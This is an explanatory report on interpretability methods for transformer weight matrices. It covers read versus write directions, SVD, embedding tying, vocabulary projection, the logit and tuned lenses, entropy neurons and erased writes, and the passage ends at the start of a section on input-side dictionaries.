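# Choosing which side of a weight matrix to analyze in interpretability

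## What a weight matrix reads and what it writes

A weight matrix is a grid of numbers that a neural network uses to turn one vector into another. Training sets these numbers, and they hold most of what a language model learns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study parts such as weight matrices to try to work out how a trained network produces its outputs.

Every weight matrix has an input side, the set of directions in the incoming vector that it responds to, and an output side, the set of directions it can add to its output. The two sides can have different meanings, yet analysts often look at only one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that earlier work classified neurons by the texts that activate them or by their output weights, and paid little attention to how a neuron's input and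 output relate. To choose a side, an analyst first needs to know where each matrix sits in the model and what each of its sides connects to.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens. Tokens are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) puts typical vocabularies at 30,000 to 130,000 tokens. The model starts by looking up each token's vector in its embedding matrix, W_E. Each vector has 768 to 8,192 entries in Guha's range, far fewer than the vocabulary has tokens, so the token vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another.

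A transformer keeps one running vector at each token position, and every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream and described each layer as reading from it through one linear map and writing to it through another. Reading a direction v means taking the dot product v · x with the stream x, which equals the lengths of the two vectors times the cosine of the angle between them. The result is large when x points along v, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. Writing a direction u means adding some multiple of u to the stream. Because layers only add to the stream, a component "deletes" something by writing its negative.

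Transformers alternate two kinds of layer. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between token positions. Each head has four matrices. W_Q turns the stream at the current position into a short vector, the query, and W_K turns the stream at the current position and each earlier one into another short vector, the key. Each head has its own small space for queries and keys, often with 64 or 128 dimensions. The dot product of a query and a key is an attention score, and the softmax function turns each query's scores into positive weights that sum to one. W_V compresses the stream at each source position into a value vector. The head uses the attention weights to average the value vectors, and W_O expands the result back to the length of the stream.

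Elhage and colleagues noted that these four matrices only ever act in pairs, so a head really has two:

- QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, which sets where the head attends;
- OV = W_O W_V, which sets what the head moves once it attends.

There is a good reason to prefer the products. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the argument for any two linear maps in a row: rotate the vector that passes between them, undo the rotation in the second map, and the output stays exactly the same. The axes of a head's private space are therefore arbitrary. Entry 17 of a value vector has no meaning that would survive such a rotation, whereas OV comes out the same every time. (OV and QK are the shortest examples of effective weights, the products of matrices along a path through the model.)

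The other kind of layer is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. A plain neuron has one read direction w_in and one write direction w_out. It adds

f(w_in · x) w_out

to the stream, where f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Since f acts on each neuron separately, rotating the neurons' axes would change the model's behavior. That makes a single neuron a legitimate thing to study in a way that a single entry of a value vector is not, though it does not guarantee that the neuron has one tidy meaning.

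Many recent models use gated neurons instead, which have two read directions. Llama and OLMo use a version with the name SwiGLU, as do PaLM and Qwen according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026); Gemma uses a close relative, GeGLU. A SwiGLU neuron adds

Swish(w_gate · x) (w_in · x) w_out

to the stream. Swish(g) is g times the logistic function of g. It is close to g when g is large and positive, and it dips slightly below zero when g is negative. Suppose the gate reads 3, so that Swish gives about 2.86. If w_in · x is 2, the neuron adds 5.7 times w_out. If w_in · x is −2, it subtracts the same amount. And if the gate reads −1 while w_in · x is 2, Swish gives about −0.27 and the neuron subtracts a little, roughly 0.54 times w_out.

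Gerstner and Schütze observe that flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves a gated neuron's behavior unchanged. So if w_out points toward "French", w_out alone doesn't show whether the neuron promotes or suppresses French. This ambiguity doesn't arise for a plain ReLU neuron, which can only add a positive multiple of its write direction.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U takes the dot product of the final stream with each vocabulary token's vector. The results are the logits, raw scores that a softmax converts into probabilities for the next token.

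Modern transformers normalize the stream before each layer reads it. Standard layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned weight γ; RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, leaves out the mean. Because γ has already scaled the stream's entries, the direction that a stored read vector w effectively reads is w multiplied entry by entry by γ. Elhage and colleagues fold the learned weights and the mean subtraction into the neighboring matrix before they interpret it. The only remaining step is division by a single number, which changes how strongly a component responds at a given position but not which direction it reads. The write side does not need this correction in a model that normalizes only at the entrance to each layer.

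### Rows, columns, left and right

Whether a weight matrix reads with its rows or its columns depends on how the multiplication is written. With column vectors, a matrix W acts as y = Wx. Each entry of y is the dot product of a row of W with x, so the rows determine what W reads from x. The output y is also the sum of the columns of W, each scaled by the corresponding entry of x, so W writes in the directions of its columns. Under this convention, the main matrices of a transformer read and write as follows.

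| Matrix | Rows × columns | Reads from | Writes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding W_E | d_model × vocabulary | token identity | residual stream |
| W_in | neurons × d_model | residual stream | neurons |
| W_gate (gated models only) | neurons × d_model | residual stream | neurons, as the gate |
| W_out | d_model × neurons | neurons | residual stream |
| W_Q and W_K | d_head × d_model | residual stream | head's private space |
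| W_V | d_head × d_model | residual stream at the source position | head's private space |
| W_O | d_model × d_head | head's private space | residual stream at the current position |
| OV | d_model × d_model | residual stream at the source position | residual stream at the current position |
| QK | d_model × d_model | residual stream at both positions: query on the left, key on the right | nothing; it yields a score |
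| Unembedding W_U | vocabulary × d_model | residual stream | logits |

Here d_model is the length of the stream vector and d_head the length of a head's private vectors.

Much of the literature uses the row convention instead. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, write vectors as rows and multiply by the matrix on the right, y = xM. Every matrix is then the transpose of its column-convention counterpart, so the columns of W_in read, the rows of W_out write, and the OV matrix becomes W_V W_O. The popular interpretability library TransformerLens also uses this convention. According to its *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/attention.py* (2026), the attention weights have the shape d_model by d_head and "multiply on the right".

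The way software stores weights can also cause confusion about which side reads and which writes. In PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.linear*, the stored weight A has shape output features by input features, so its rows read and its columns write, as in y = Wx, even though the function's formula, y = xAᵀ + b, looks like the row convention. PyTorch's example layer, which maps 20 inputs to 30 outputs, holds a 30 × 20 matrix. The Hugging Face version of GPT-2, a model often studied in interpretability research, uses a different layer called Conv1D. *カスタムレイヤーとユーティリティ*, Hugging Face's documentation page on custom layers, says Conv1D works like a linear layer except that "the weights are transposed". The layout can be identified from the shape of a rectangular matrix such as W_in, but not from the shape of a square one, and OV is always square. A safe check is to feed in a known vector and compare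 the product with what the model computes.

### Singular value decomposition

An OV matrix has no neurons to serve as ready-made units, so analysts need another way to split it into parts. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, or SVD, which exists for every matrix:

W = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the columns u₁, u₂, … of U. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are positive strengths. Each term is a rank-one component, a piece of the matrix with a single read direction and a single write direction. Multiplying by x shows what it does:

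Wx = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

The matrix takes the dot product of the input with v₁, multiplies it by σ₁, and adds that multiple of u₁ to the output. It does the same for every other pair of singular vectors. The read directions are therefore the columns of V, and the write directions are the columns of U.

*Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* compares these pairs to the neurons of an MLP, which also have one input direction and one output direction each. The comparison is useful within limits. Unlike neurons, SVD pairs have no nonlinearity between reading and writing. The number of pairs can't exceed the number of rows or columns in the matrix, whereas an MLP has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so some neurons must overlap. SVD also makes its directions orthogonal whether or not the model's own concepts are. When two singular values are nearly equal, their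 individual directions are unstable. Signs are arbitrary here too, because flipping u₁ and v₁ together gives the same matrix, so a write direction's sign is meaningful only alongside its read direction.

The columns of U are the left singular vectors, and the columns of V are the right singular vectors. In the column convention, the left singular vectors are the write directions and the right singular vectors are the read directions. The row convention transposes the matrix, which swaps them, so two papers can both report on "left singular vectors of OV" while describing opposite sides of the head. From here on, this report uses "read direction" and "write direction", which mean the same thing under either convention.

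The QK matrix breaks this pattern because it writes nothing. It takes in two stream vectors and returns one number. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, write the score for a query token r and a key token s as rᵀΩs, where Ω is the QK matrix, and expand it with the SVD:

rᵀΩs = σ₁(r · u₁)(v₁ · s) + σ₂(r · u₂)(v₂ · s) + …

The first term is large only if the query token contains u₁ and the key token contains v₁, so both are read directions. Franco and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model whose true features they knew. They trained a head to attend whenever one chosen feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. After training, the head's QK matrix had one large singular value, with the query feature along its left singular vector and the key feature along its right. QK is also the only matrix that is the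 same under either convention. TransformerLens' *transformer lens.components* builds it as W_Q W_Kᵀ, with the query on the left, and its W_Q and W_K are the transposes of the column-convention ones, so the product doesn't change.

### Tied and untied embeddings

To describe a direction in the residual stream in words, an analyst usually compares it with one of the model's two sets of token vectors. The model writes a column of W_E to the stream when it receives a token, and it reads the stream with a row of W_U when it scores a token as the next one. In a model with tied embeddings, the two sets are identical (W_U = W_Eᵀ). GPT-2 and Gemma tie their embeddings, and so do small recent models such as SmolLM2 and Llama-3.2, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). Larger models mostly keep two separate matrices, as DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 do. The Qwen3 family ties them up to 4 billion parameters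 and unties them from 8 billion.

Elhage and colleagues explain why unembedding is not embedding in reverse, using a transformer with no layers, whose logits are W_U W_E. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". If W_U undid W_E, the model would instead predict that every token repeats itself. When the two matrices are tied (W_U = W_Eᵀ), their product W_Eᵀ W_E is symmetric. Ignoring normalization, this direct path therefore gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", and the layers in between have to produce any difference between the two scores.

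When the input and output embedding matrices are not tied, they become different during training. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, measured the cosine similarity between each token's input vector and its output vector in an untied 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. The average was 0.012, about what unrelated directions would give. Fitting the best linear map from one set of vectors to the other raised it only to 0.574. *Rethinking Weight Tying* (2026) points out that when the two matrices are misaligned, the same direction in the residual stream can correspond to different tokens depending on which matrix the analyst uses.

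A tied model uses one matrix for both input and output, which removes the ambiguity, but that matrix seems to be shaped more by its output role. Lopardo and colleagues compared the single matrix of a tied OLMo model with both matrices of the untied one, again after fitting a linear map. It resembled the untied output matrix (0.719) more than the untied input matrix (0.525). The two models were also trained on different versions of the dataset, but a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia supported the same conclusion. The bias appears to arise early in training, when the error signal from the output end dominates the shared matrix; scaling up the signal from the input end reduced it. The shared matrix is therefore better suited to the question "which token does this predict?" than to "which token is this?".

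### Paris, Lyon and French

A small matrix shows how far the two sides can differ. Take a residual stream with four dimensions and, unrealistically, give each dimension to one concept: Paris, Lyon, French and German. Let the read direction be v = (1, 1, 0, 0) and the write direction u = (0, 0, 1, 0). The rank-one matrix W = uvᵀ is then:

| | from Paris | from Lyon | from French | from German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
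| **to Paris** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **to Lyon** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **to French** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **to German** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the input is Paris, (1, 0, 0, 0), its dot product with v is 1, so the matrix writes one unit of French. Lyon produces the same output. An input of German produces nothing, and neither does Paris minus Lyon, (1, −1, 0, 0), because the two contributions cancel. No later layer can therefore recover from the matrix's output which of the two cities was in the input.

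This matrix's write direction matches French perfectly, with a cosine of 1. Its read direction lies halfway between Paris and Lyon, and its cosine with each is only 0.71. An analyst who inspects only the output side would label the component "French" and might well expect it to respond to *baguette* or to a sentence in French, but it responds to neither. If the analyst inspects only the input side, they would find two cities and could guess that the component detects place names, but they wouldn't learn that it promotes French.

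The transpose, Wᵀ = vuᵀ, reads French and writes Paris and Lyon in equal amounts, so the input side now has one concept and the output side mixes two. If the model has to name the capital of France, some other component must favor Paris over Lyon. The two matrices contain the same numbers in a different layout, so a mistake about storage order produces no error message and leads to a plausible account of the wrong component.

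The read direction shows when a component acts, and the write direction shows what it then does. W adds French when Paris or Lyon is present in the stream, so analyzing only one side would miss either the trigger or the effect.

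## Reading the output side through the vocabulary

In the toy matrix above, the write direction was easy to label because one dimension of the stream stood for French. The dimensions of a real residual stream have no labels, so analysts usually describe a write direction using tokens from the vocabulary. They multiply the direction by the unembedding matrix and look at which tokens it would promote or suppress. This method, called vocabulary projection, uses only the weights, so the analyst doesn't have to run the model or choose any text.

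### From a write direction to a list of tokens

For a single MLP neuron with write direction w_out, the procedure is as follows.

1. Apply the fixed parts of the final normalization. For standard layer normalization, subtract the mean of w_out's entries and multiply each entry by the learned weight γ. For RMSNorm, only multiply by γ.
2. Multiply the result by W_U, which gives one score per token.
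3. Subtract the average score from every score. Adding the same number to all logits doesn't change the softmax, so only differences between tokens matter.
4. Sort the tokens by score and read both ends of the list.

Most analysts do step 1 once for the whole model by folding it into W_U. The remaining division depends on the input, so analysts can't compute its size from the weights alone. But it rescales every score equally, so it doesn't change the order of the list.

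Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, work out what the scores mean for the prediction. Suppose a neuron with write direction v has activation m on some input, and e_t is the unembedding vector of token t. Leaving normalization aside, the neuron multiplies the token's probability, before the softmax rescales everything to sum to one, by

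exp(m (e_t · v)).

The weights fix the dot product e_t · v, so it is a static score for each token. The activation m is a dynamic coefficient that changes with the input but is the same for every token. If a token's static score is 0.5 and the activation is 3, the factor exp(m e_t · v) is about 4.5. If the activation is −3, the factor is about 0.22, and the tokens at the bottom of the list gain instead.

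A negative activation of that size can't occur in a ReLU neuron but is ordinary in a gated one, which is one reason to read the bottom of the list. Another is that some neurons mainly suppress tokens. Geva and colleagues concluded that MLP layers work chiefly by promoting tokens, because tokens that lost the top position had received scores near zero on average from the strongest neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, revised this for late layers, where they found many neurons that lower the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as those containing an open parenthesis, and barely affect the rest, so the top of such a neuron's list is close to noise.

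### From activations to weights

The idea began with activations. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, recount, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It takes the stream h after some intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

LogitLens(h) = W_U · Norm(h).

This is equivalent to running the rest of the model with every later layer's contribution set to zero. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions approach the model's final output fairly steadily from layer to layer.

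Geva and colleagues applied the method to weights. An MLP layer adds its output o to the stream x, and W_U(x + o) = W_U x + W_U o, so the layer updates the token scores by W_U o, and each neuron contributes one part of that update. They sampled ten write directions per layer from GPT-2 and from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, and asked graduate students to look for patterns shared by at least four of each direction's top 30 tokens. One GPT-2 neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". The annotators tied 36.7% of the top tokens to a concept in GPT-2 and 55.1% in WikiLM, compared with 16% and 22.7% for random vectors with matching statistics.

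The random baseline matters because people find patterns in almost any list of 30 words. Even allowing for it, well over a third of GPT-2's top tokens fitted no pattern the annotators could name. Projecting a whole MLP layer's output worked worse than projecting single neurons. Excluding common words and punctuation, annotators matched only 11.8% of tokens to a pattern in GPT-2 and 19.7% in WikiLM.

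Geva and colleagues also tested whether the labels predict behavior. They picked ten write directions in GPT-2 whose top tokens were words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Belrose and colleagues instead switched off the neurons with the most toxic token lists. This reduced toxicity in OPT-125M but had no significant effect in four other small models, including GPT-2 Medium. A readable token list is therefore a reasonable guide to what a neuron can do when forced on, but a weaker guide to what the model depends on it for.

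Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the projection to every weight matrix, including those that read from the residual stream. They project both sides of an attention head's OV matrix, which gives a vocabulary-by-vocabulary table of how attending to one token changes the score of another. They assume that the model's output head is a single matrix, as in the GPT family, whereas BERT and T5 have a small nonlinear network there. They also leave out normalization because, they argue, it changes only the size of an update, not its direction. This is harmless for most neurons, but a later example shows a group of neurons that work entirely through size.

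### Kurtosis as a sign of a coherent output

A model has tens of thousands of neurons or more, too many for anyone to read every list. Geva and colleagues' annotators needed 8.5 minutes per vector. A statistic that picks out the promising lists is therefore useful, and the usual choice is the kurtosis of the projected scores:

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴,

where z runs over all the tokens' scores, μ is their mean and σ their standard deviation. The fourth power gives extreme scores most of the weight. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a random write direction typically comes close to that.

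Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens whose scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. If 50 of those scores are raised by 10, the standard deviation rises only to 1.05, but the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 11. Lowering the same 50 scores by 10 gives the same kurtosis, so an analyst also needs the skew, the corresponding average of third powers, to tell the two cases apart. The skew is about +0.9 when the neuron promotes the tokens and −0.9 when it suppresses them.

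Gurnee and colleagues used these statistics to sort the neurons of GPT-2 Medium. They call neurons with high kurtosis and positive skew prediction neurons; one of these promotes the years 1700 to 2050. Neurons with high kurtosis and negative skew are suppression neurons. Partition neurons raise the scores of one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest; one separates tokens that begin with a space from those that don't. High kurtosis doesn't identify partition neurons, so the variance of the scores is a better indicator. For example, a neuron that adds 1 to half the tokens and subtracts 1 from the other half has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value, even though its effect is coherent.

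More recent evidence comes from *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), which presents ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weights into directions of high kurtosis. The paper compares neurons that earlier work had identified as promoting a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. The comparison is partly circular, because the concept neurons were already known for their clean vocabulary projections. The paper also tracks OLMo 2 through training and shows that kurtosis rises sharply early on, so it is learned rather than a by-product of the architecture.

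High kurtosis shows that a neuron acts on few tokens, but those tokens may be unrelated, so someone still has to read the lists selected by kurtosis. Some of the tokens may also be meaningless. Avrahamy and colleagues had to mask "glitch tokens", which the model hardly saw in training and whose vectors have extreme lengths. Gurnee and colleagues removed the effect of length by using cosines instead of dot products when they compared neurons across layers.

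### Why late layers read better

A write from an early layer can affect the logits both directly, by staying in the residual stream until the unembedding, and indirectly, by changing what later layers write. Vocabulary projection captures only the direct effect. That is nearly all of the effect for a neuron in the last MLP layer, since only the final normalization lies between it and the unembedding, but it may be a small part for a neuron in layer 2.

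Across five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random seeds, Gurnee and colleagues found that prediction neurons became steadily more common after the network's midpoint, until the very end, where suppression neurons were more common. GPT-2's tied embeddings could have caused this pattern, but five Pythia models without tied embeddings showed much the same one.

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured the change directly in 12-layer models of GPT-2 Small's size. He projected what each layer wrote onto the vocabulary and took the angle between those scores and the model's final logits. An angle of 0° means the layer wrote the final answer, and 90° means its scores were unrelated to it. Attention layers stayed between 75° and 96° at every depth. MLP layers stayed near 85° until the last four layers, where they fell to about 55°. On average, the model's final prediction became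 the lens's top token, and stayed there, at layer 9.2. At 39% of positions, this happened only in the last layer.

Oskin's explanation is that attention averages vectors from many positions, and if those vectors already contained predictions, averaging would blur them together. To test this, he rotated the heads' value vectors 10° toward the directions that the unembedding reads. This damaged the model's predictions 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When he removed the averaging across positions, the ratio fell to 1.05.

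Geva and colleagues found nameable concepts at every depth, which is compatible with these angles because the two measurements differ. Oskin's angle compares a write with the final prediction, whereas the annotators judged only whether the top tokens belonged together. A direction in layer 3 can have a list of top tokens that are all drinks and still do little to make the model output "coffee". In an early layer, the list is therefore better evidence of what a direction is associated with than of how it affects the output.

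### The tuned lens

The logit lens also assumes that every layer represents a given thing in the same directions as the final layer. Belrose and colleagues found that this assumption often fails. The statistics of the residual stream drift gradually with depth and often change sharply at the final layer, and a few dimensions with very large values can dominate some layers and not others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 on their example text. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the current input token.

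Even where the output looks sensible, the lens can systematically favor some tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over many texts and compared them with the model's average final predictions. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits.

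Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a learned translation before the unembedding:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b).

Each layer has its own matrix A, which converts that layer's directions into those of the final layer, and its own constant vector b, which stands in for the average contribution of the layers the lens skips. Training keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts A and b to make the lens's prediction match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Across the models Belrose and colleagues tested, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. Directions that strongly affected the lens's predictions also tended to strongly affect the model's. At one layer of Pythia 410M, the effect of removing a direction from the lens's input had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the effect of removing it from the model.

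To apply it to weights, an analyst multiplies a write direction by its layer's A before projecting. The benefit here is much less clear. Belrose and colleagues scored token lists automatically, by how similar the top tokens are to one another in a separate set of word vectors, and used shuffled weights as the baseline. The tuned lens gave higher scores for the real write directions of Pythia 125M's neurons, but also for the shuffled ones:

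| | Real write directions | Shuffled weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.011 |
| Tuned lens | 0.163 | 0.153 | 0.010 |

Without the baseline, the tuned lens would appear to double readability. It did widen the gap over the baseline for some other ways of splitting up the weights, but both lenses did poorly in preliminary experiments with larger models. In the OV matrices, most singular vectors were no more readable than random ones, though a minority were much more readable.

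The translation can also mislead, because it is trained to predict the final output and can therefore make a direction look as if it promotes the answer when the two only tend to occur together. And because A is a single fixed matrix per layer, it can only capture the average effect of later layers, while their actual response to a write depends on the rest of the context.

Researchers in 2026 still widely use the plain logit lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can explain closed ones, uses it and reruns one analysis with tuned lenses as a check. The results changed little, though the check used a single random seed. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that tools now cover newer architectures such as Llama, but most implementations remain practical only below about 10 billion parameters.

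Anthropic has proposed a Jacobian lens, which also corrects for changes in representation between layers. Early outside results are mixed. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and argues that both lenses work, but the Jacobian lens works better. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that replication failed on a much older and smaller model.

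Even with these corrections, the vocabulary does not fully describe the stream. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never appear among the top tokens. Three kinds of write show how this happens.

### Writes that the unembedding barely reads

Gurnee and colleagues sorted GPT-2 Medium's neurons by the length of their weight vectors. Training penalizes long weight vectors, so a neuron that keeps one is probably useful. Yet a neuron in the last layer, with the 15th largest weights in the model, had the flattest vocabulary projection of all, moving every token's score by almost the same tiny amount. When the researchers forced its activation up, the ranking of the tokens hardly changed, but the model's probabilities spread more evenly over them. They called it an entropy neuron because entropy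 measures that spread.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained how such neurons work. The team computed the SVD of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix and found that its 768 singular values drop almost to zero at around number 755. The last dozen or so read directions therefore form an effective null space, where the stream can hold large amounts without any noticeable direct effect on the logits. Six entropy neurons in the last layer write almost exclusively into this space. Their output still makes the stream longer, and the final normalization divides the whole stream by its size, so every logit shrinks toward the average and the model becomes less confident.

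This example uses a model with three tokens and a four-dimensional stream. The unembedding reads "tea" from the first dimension, "coffee" from the second and "milk" from the third, and does not use the fourth. Before the unembedding, RMSNorm with γ = 1 divides the stream by its root mean square. The example compares two possible writes to the stream (8, 4, 2, 4), one of (0, 2, 0, 0) and one eight times as long, (0, 0, 0, 16).

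| | Stream | Divided by | Logits (tea, coffee, milk) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No write | (8, 4, 2, 4) | 5 | 1.60, 0.80, 0.40 | 57%, 26%, 17% |
| Small write | (8, 6, 2, 4) | 5.48 | 1.46, 1.10, 0.37 | 49%, 34%, 16% |
| Large write | (8, 4, 2, 20) | 11 | 0.73, 0.36, 0.18 | 44%, 31%, 25% |

Vocabulary projection gives the small write the scores (0, 2, 0), which identify it as a coffee neuron. The large write gets (0, 0, 0). If the divisor stayed at 5, the large write would change no logit differences, and "tea" would still lead "coffee" by 0.80. But the large write raises the divisor to 11, which reduces the lead to 0.36 and lowers the probability of "tea" by more than the coffee neuron does.

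Stolfo and colleagues ran the same comparison in GPT-2 Small. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, once letting the normalization's divisor change and once holding it at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results didn't differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The tuned lens doesn't help with these neurons because they are in the last layer, with no later layers to correct for.

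An analyst can find candidates from the weights alone. One sign is a long write direction whose projected scores have little variance. Another is that a large share of the write direction's length lies along the bottom singular vectors of W_U. Stolfo and colleagues used the bottom 12 of 768 for GPT-2 Small and the bottom 40 for LLaMA2 7B, about 1% of that model's stream dimensions. They also ran the ablation with the divisor held fixed and with it free to change, because a neuron whose output only matters to later layers, or one that does very little, could also have a flat projection.

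### Writes that later layers use

Outside the last layer, a component may write output for another component to read, and that output may not correspond to any token. Gurnee and colleagues give an example in GPT-2 Medium. Attention heads often place most of their attention on the first token of the text, which marks its beginning. The vector that the median head moves from this marker is about 19 times shorter than the one it moves from an average token, so attending to the marker effectively switches the head off. A neuron in layer 4 writes a direction that one head in layer 5 reads into its query, which steers the head toward the marker. When the researchers deleted the neuron's contribution to that head's input, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew.

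This neuron's effect depends on the dot product of its write direction with a direction that the head's QK matrix reads, not on the unembedding. The neuron's token list might be noise or might look meaningful by accident, but either way it wouldn't show that the neuron affects attention.

The amount that a component writes outside the vocabulary's directions is harder to interpret than it looks. In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, Bhargav and Gu (2024) trained a three-layer transformer on sequences in which each vector is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant vector. The inputs have 40 dimensions, so the embedding can fill at most 40 of the residual stream's 128. They took what the first layer's OV circuits moved, removed the part within the embedding's span, and found that the remainder had 84.15% of the original length. They concluded that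 most of the information goes into directions that the embedding doesn't use.

The number is close to what chance would give. A random vector in 128 dimensions has on average 88/128 of its squared length outside any given 40-dimensional subspace, so the ratio of lengths is √(88/128), or about 83%. The measurement shows that these circuits' outputs aren't confined to the embedding's directions, but not that they lie outside them more than chance would predict. It also concerns the directions that the input embedding writes, which may differ from those that the unembedding reads. Showing that the part outside the embedding's directions matters would require ablating only that part of the output.

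The tuned lens recovers some writes of this kind. If a later MLP layer at the same position reliably turns a certain direction into a higher score for "Paris", training can build that effect into A. But the lens only predicts the output at the position where it is applied. If later heads move the information to another position and it affects the output there, training doesn't teach the lens to show it at the original position.

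### Writes that later heads erase

Direct logit attribution applies the same projection to a component's activity on a particular prompt. It takes the vector the component wrote, divides it by the final normalization's divisor for that prompt, and multiplies it by W_U. The residual stream is a sum, so the contributions of all the components, together with the embeddings and biases, add up exactly to the logits. This makes the method a natural way to investigate which heads produced an answer.

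Reading the output side through the vocabulary remains a standard tool. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies it to a model that solves Sudoku-style grids. One head lowers the scores of digits that already appear in a column it attends to and slightly raises them in neighboring columns. To check that the suppression depends on such heads, the study replaces their outputs with their averages. Doing this to a head that covers columns 4 to 6 weakened suppression by 1.43 logits in those columns and changed it by only −0.17 in a control comparison.

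The check is worthwhile because attribution gives a component credit for everything it wrote, even if a later component removes it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. They tracked the output b of one head in the first layer by measuring how much of it was present in the stream a at each later point:

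projection ratio = (a · b) / (b · b).

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means it is gone. The ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then dropped almost to 0 in the third, where six of the eight attention heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the output. To see whether these six were responding to the first head, Janiak and colleagues kept the first head's output out of the inputs the six use to compute their values. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91, compared with 0.12 normally.

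Attribution treats the write and its removal as separate, opposing contributions to the answer. Over 30 text samples, the first head's apparent effect on the gap between the two most likely tokens had a correlation of −0.70 with the erasing heads' effect. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent effect. An analyst who looked only at the first head would overestimate its influence on the output.

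Janiak and colleagues then built prompts to exploit this. One reads "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", and the model correctly continues with "bottom". The first-layer head's attribution favors "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input 300 times with unrelated text of the same length, the attribution barely changed. The head writes a vector that aligns with "bottom" whatever the text is about, so it can't be using the cupboard sentence to find the answer. Other heads with high attribution on the same prompt did respond strongly to the replacement.

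A tuned lens for an early layer could learn to downweight a direction that later heads nearly always remove, because it is trained to match the final prediction. But it would downweight that direction equally on every prompt, including those where the heads remove less of it. Janiak and colleagues recommend comparing attributions across prompts with different correct answers and combining them with activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on another text and recomputes the later layers. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, and it is not yet known how often larger models erase early outputs.

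## Choosing what to compare the input side with

The unembedding is a natural dictionary for write directions because the model multiplies the final stream by it, but read directions have no built-in dictionary. A component takes the dot product of its read direction v with whatever the stream contains at that layer, which could include a token's embedding, the output of an earlier head or a partly formed prediction. To label v, an analyst chooses a dictionary of vectors whose meanings are already known, takes the dot product of v with each one, and sorts the results. Each score is what the component would read if the stream contained only that vector, up to the normalization's divisor. The analyst therefore has to guess what reaches the component when choosing the dictionary.

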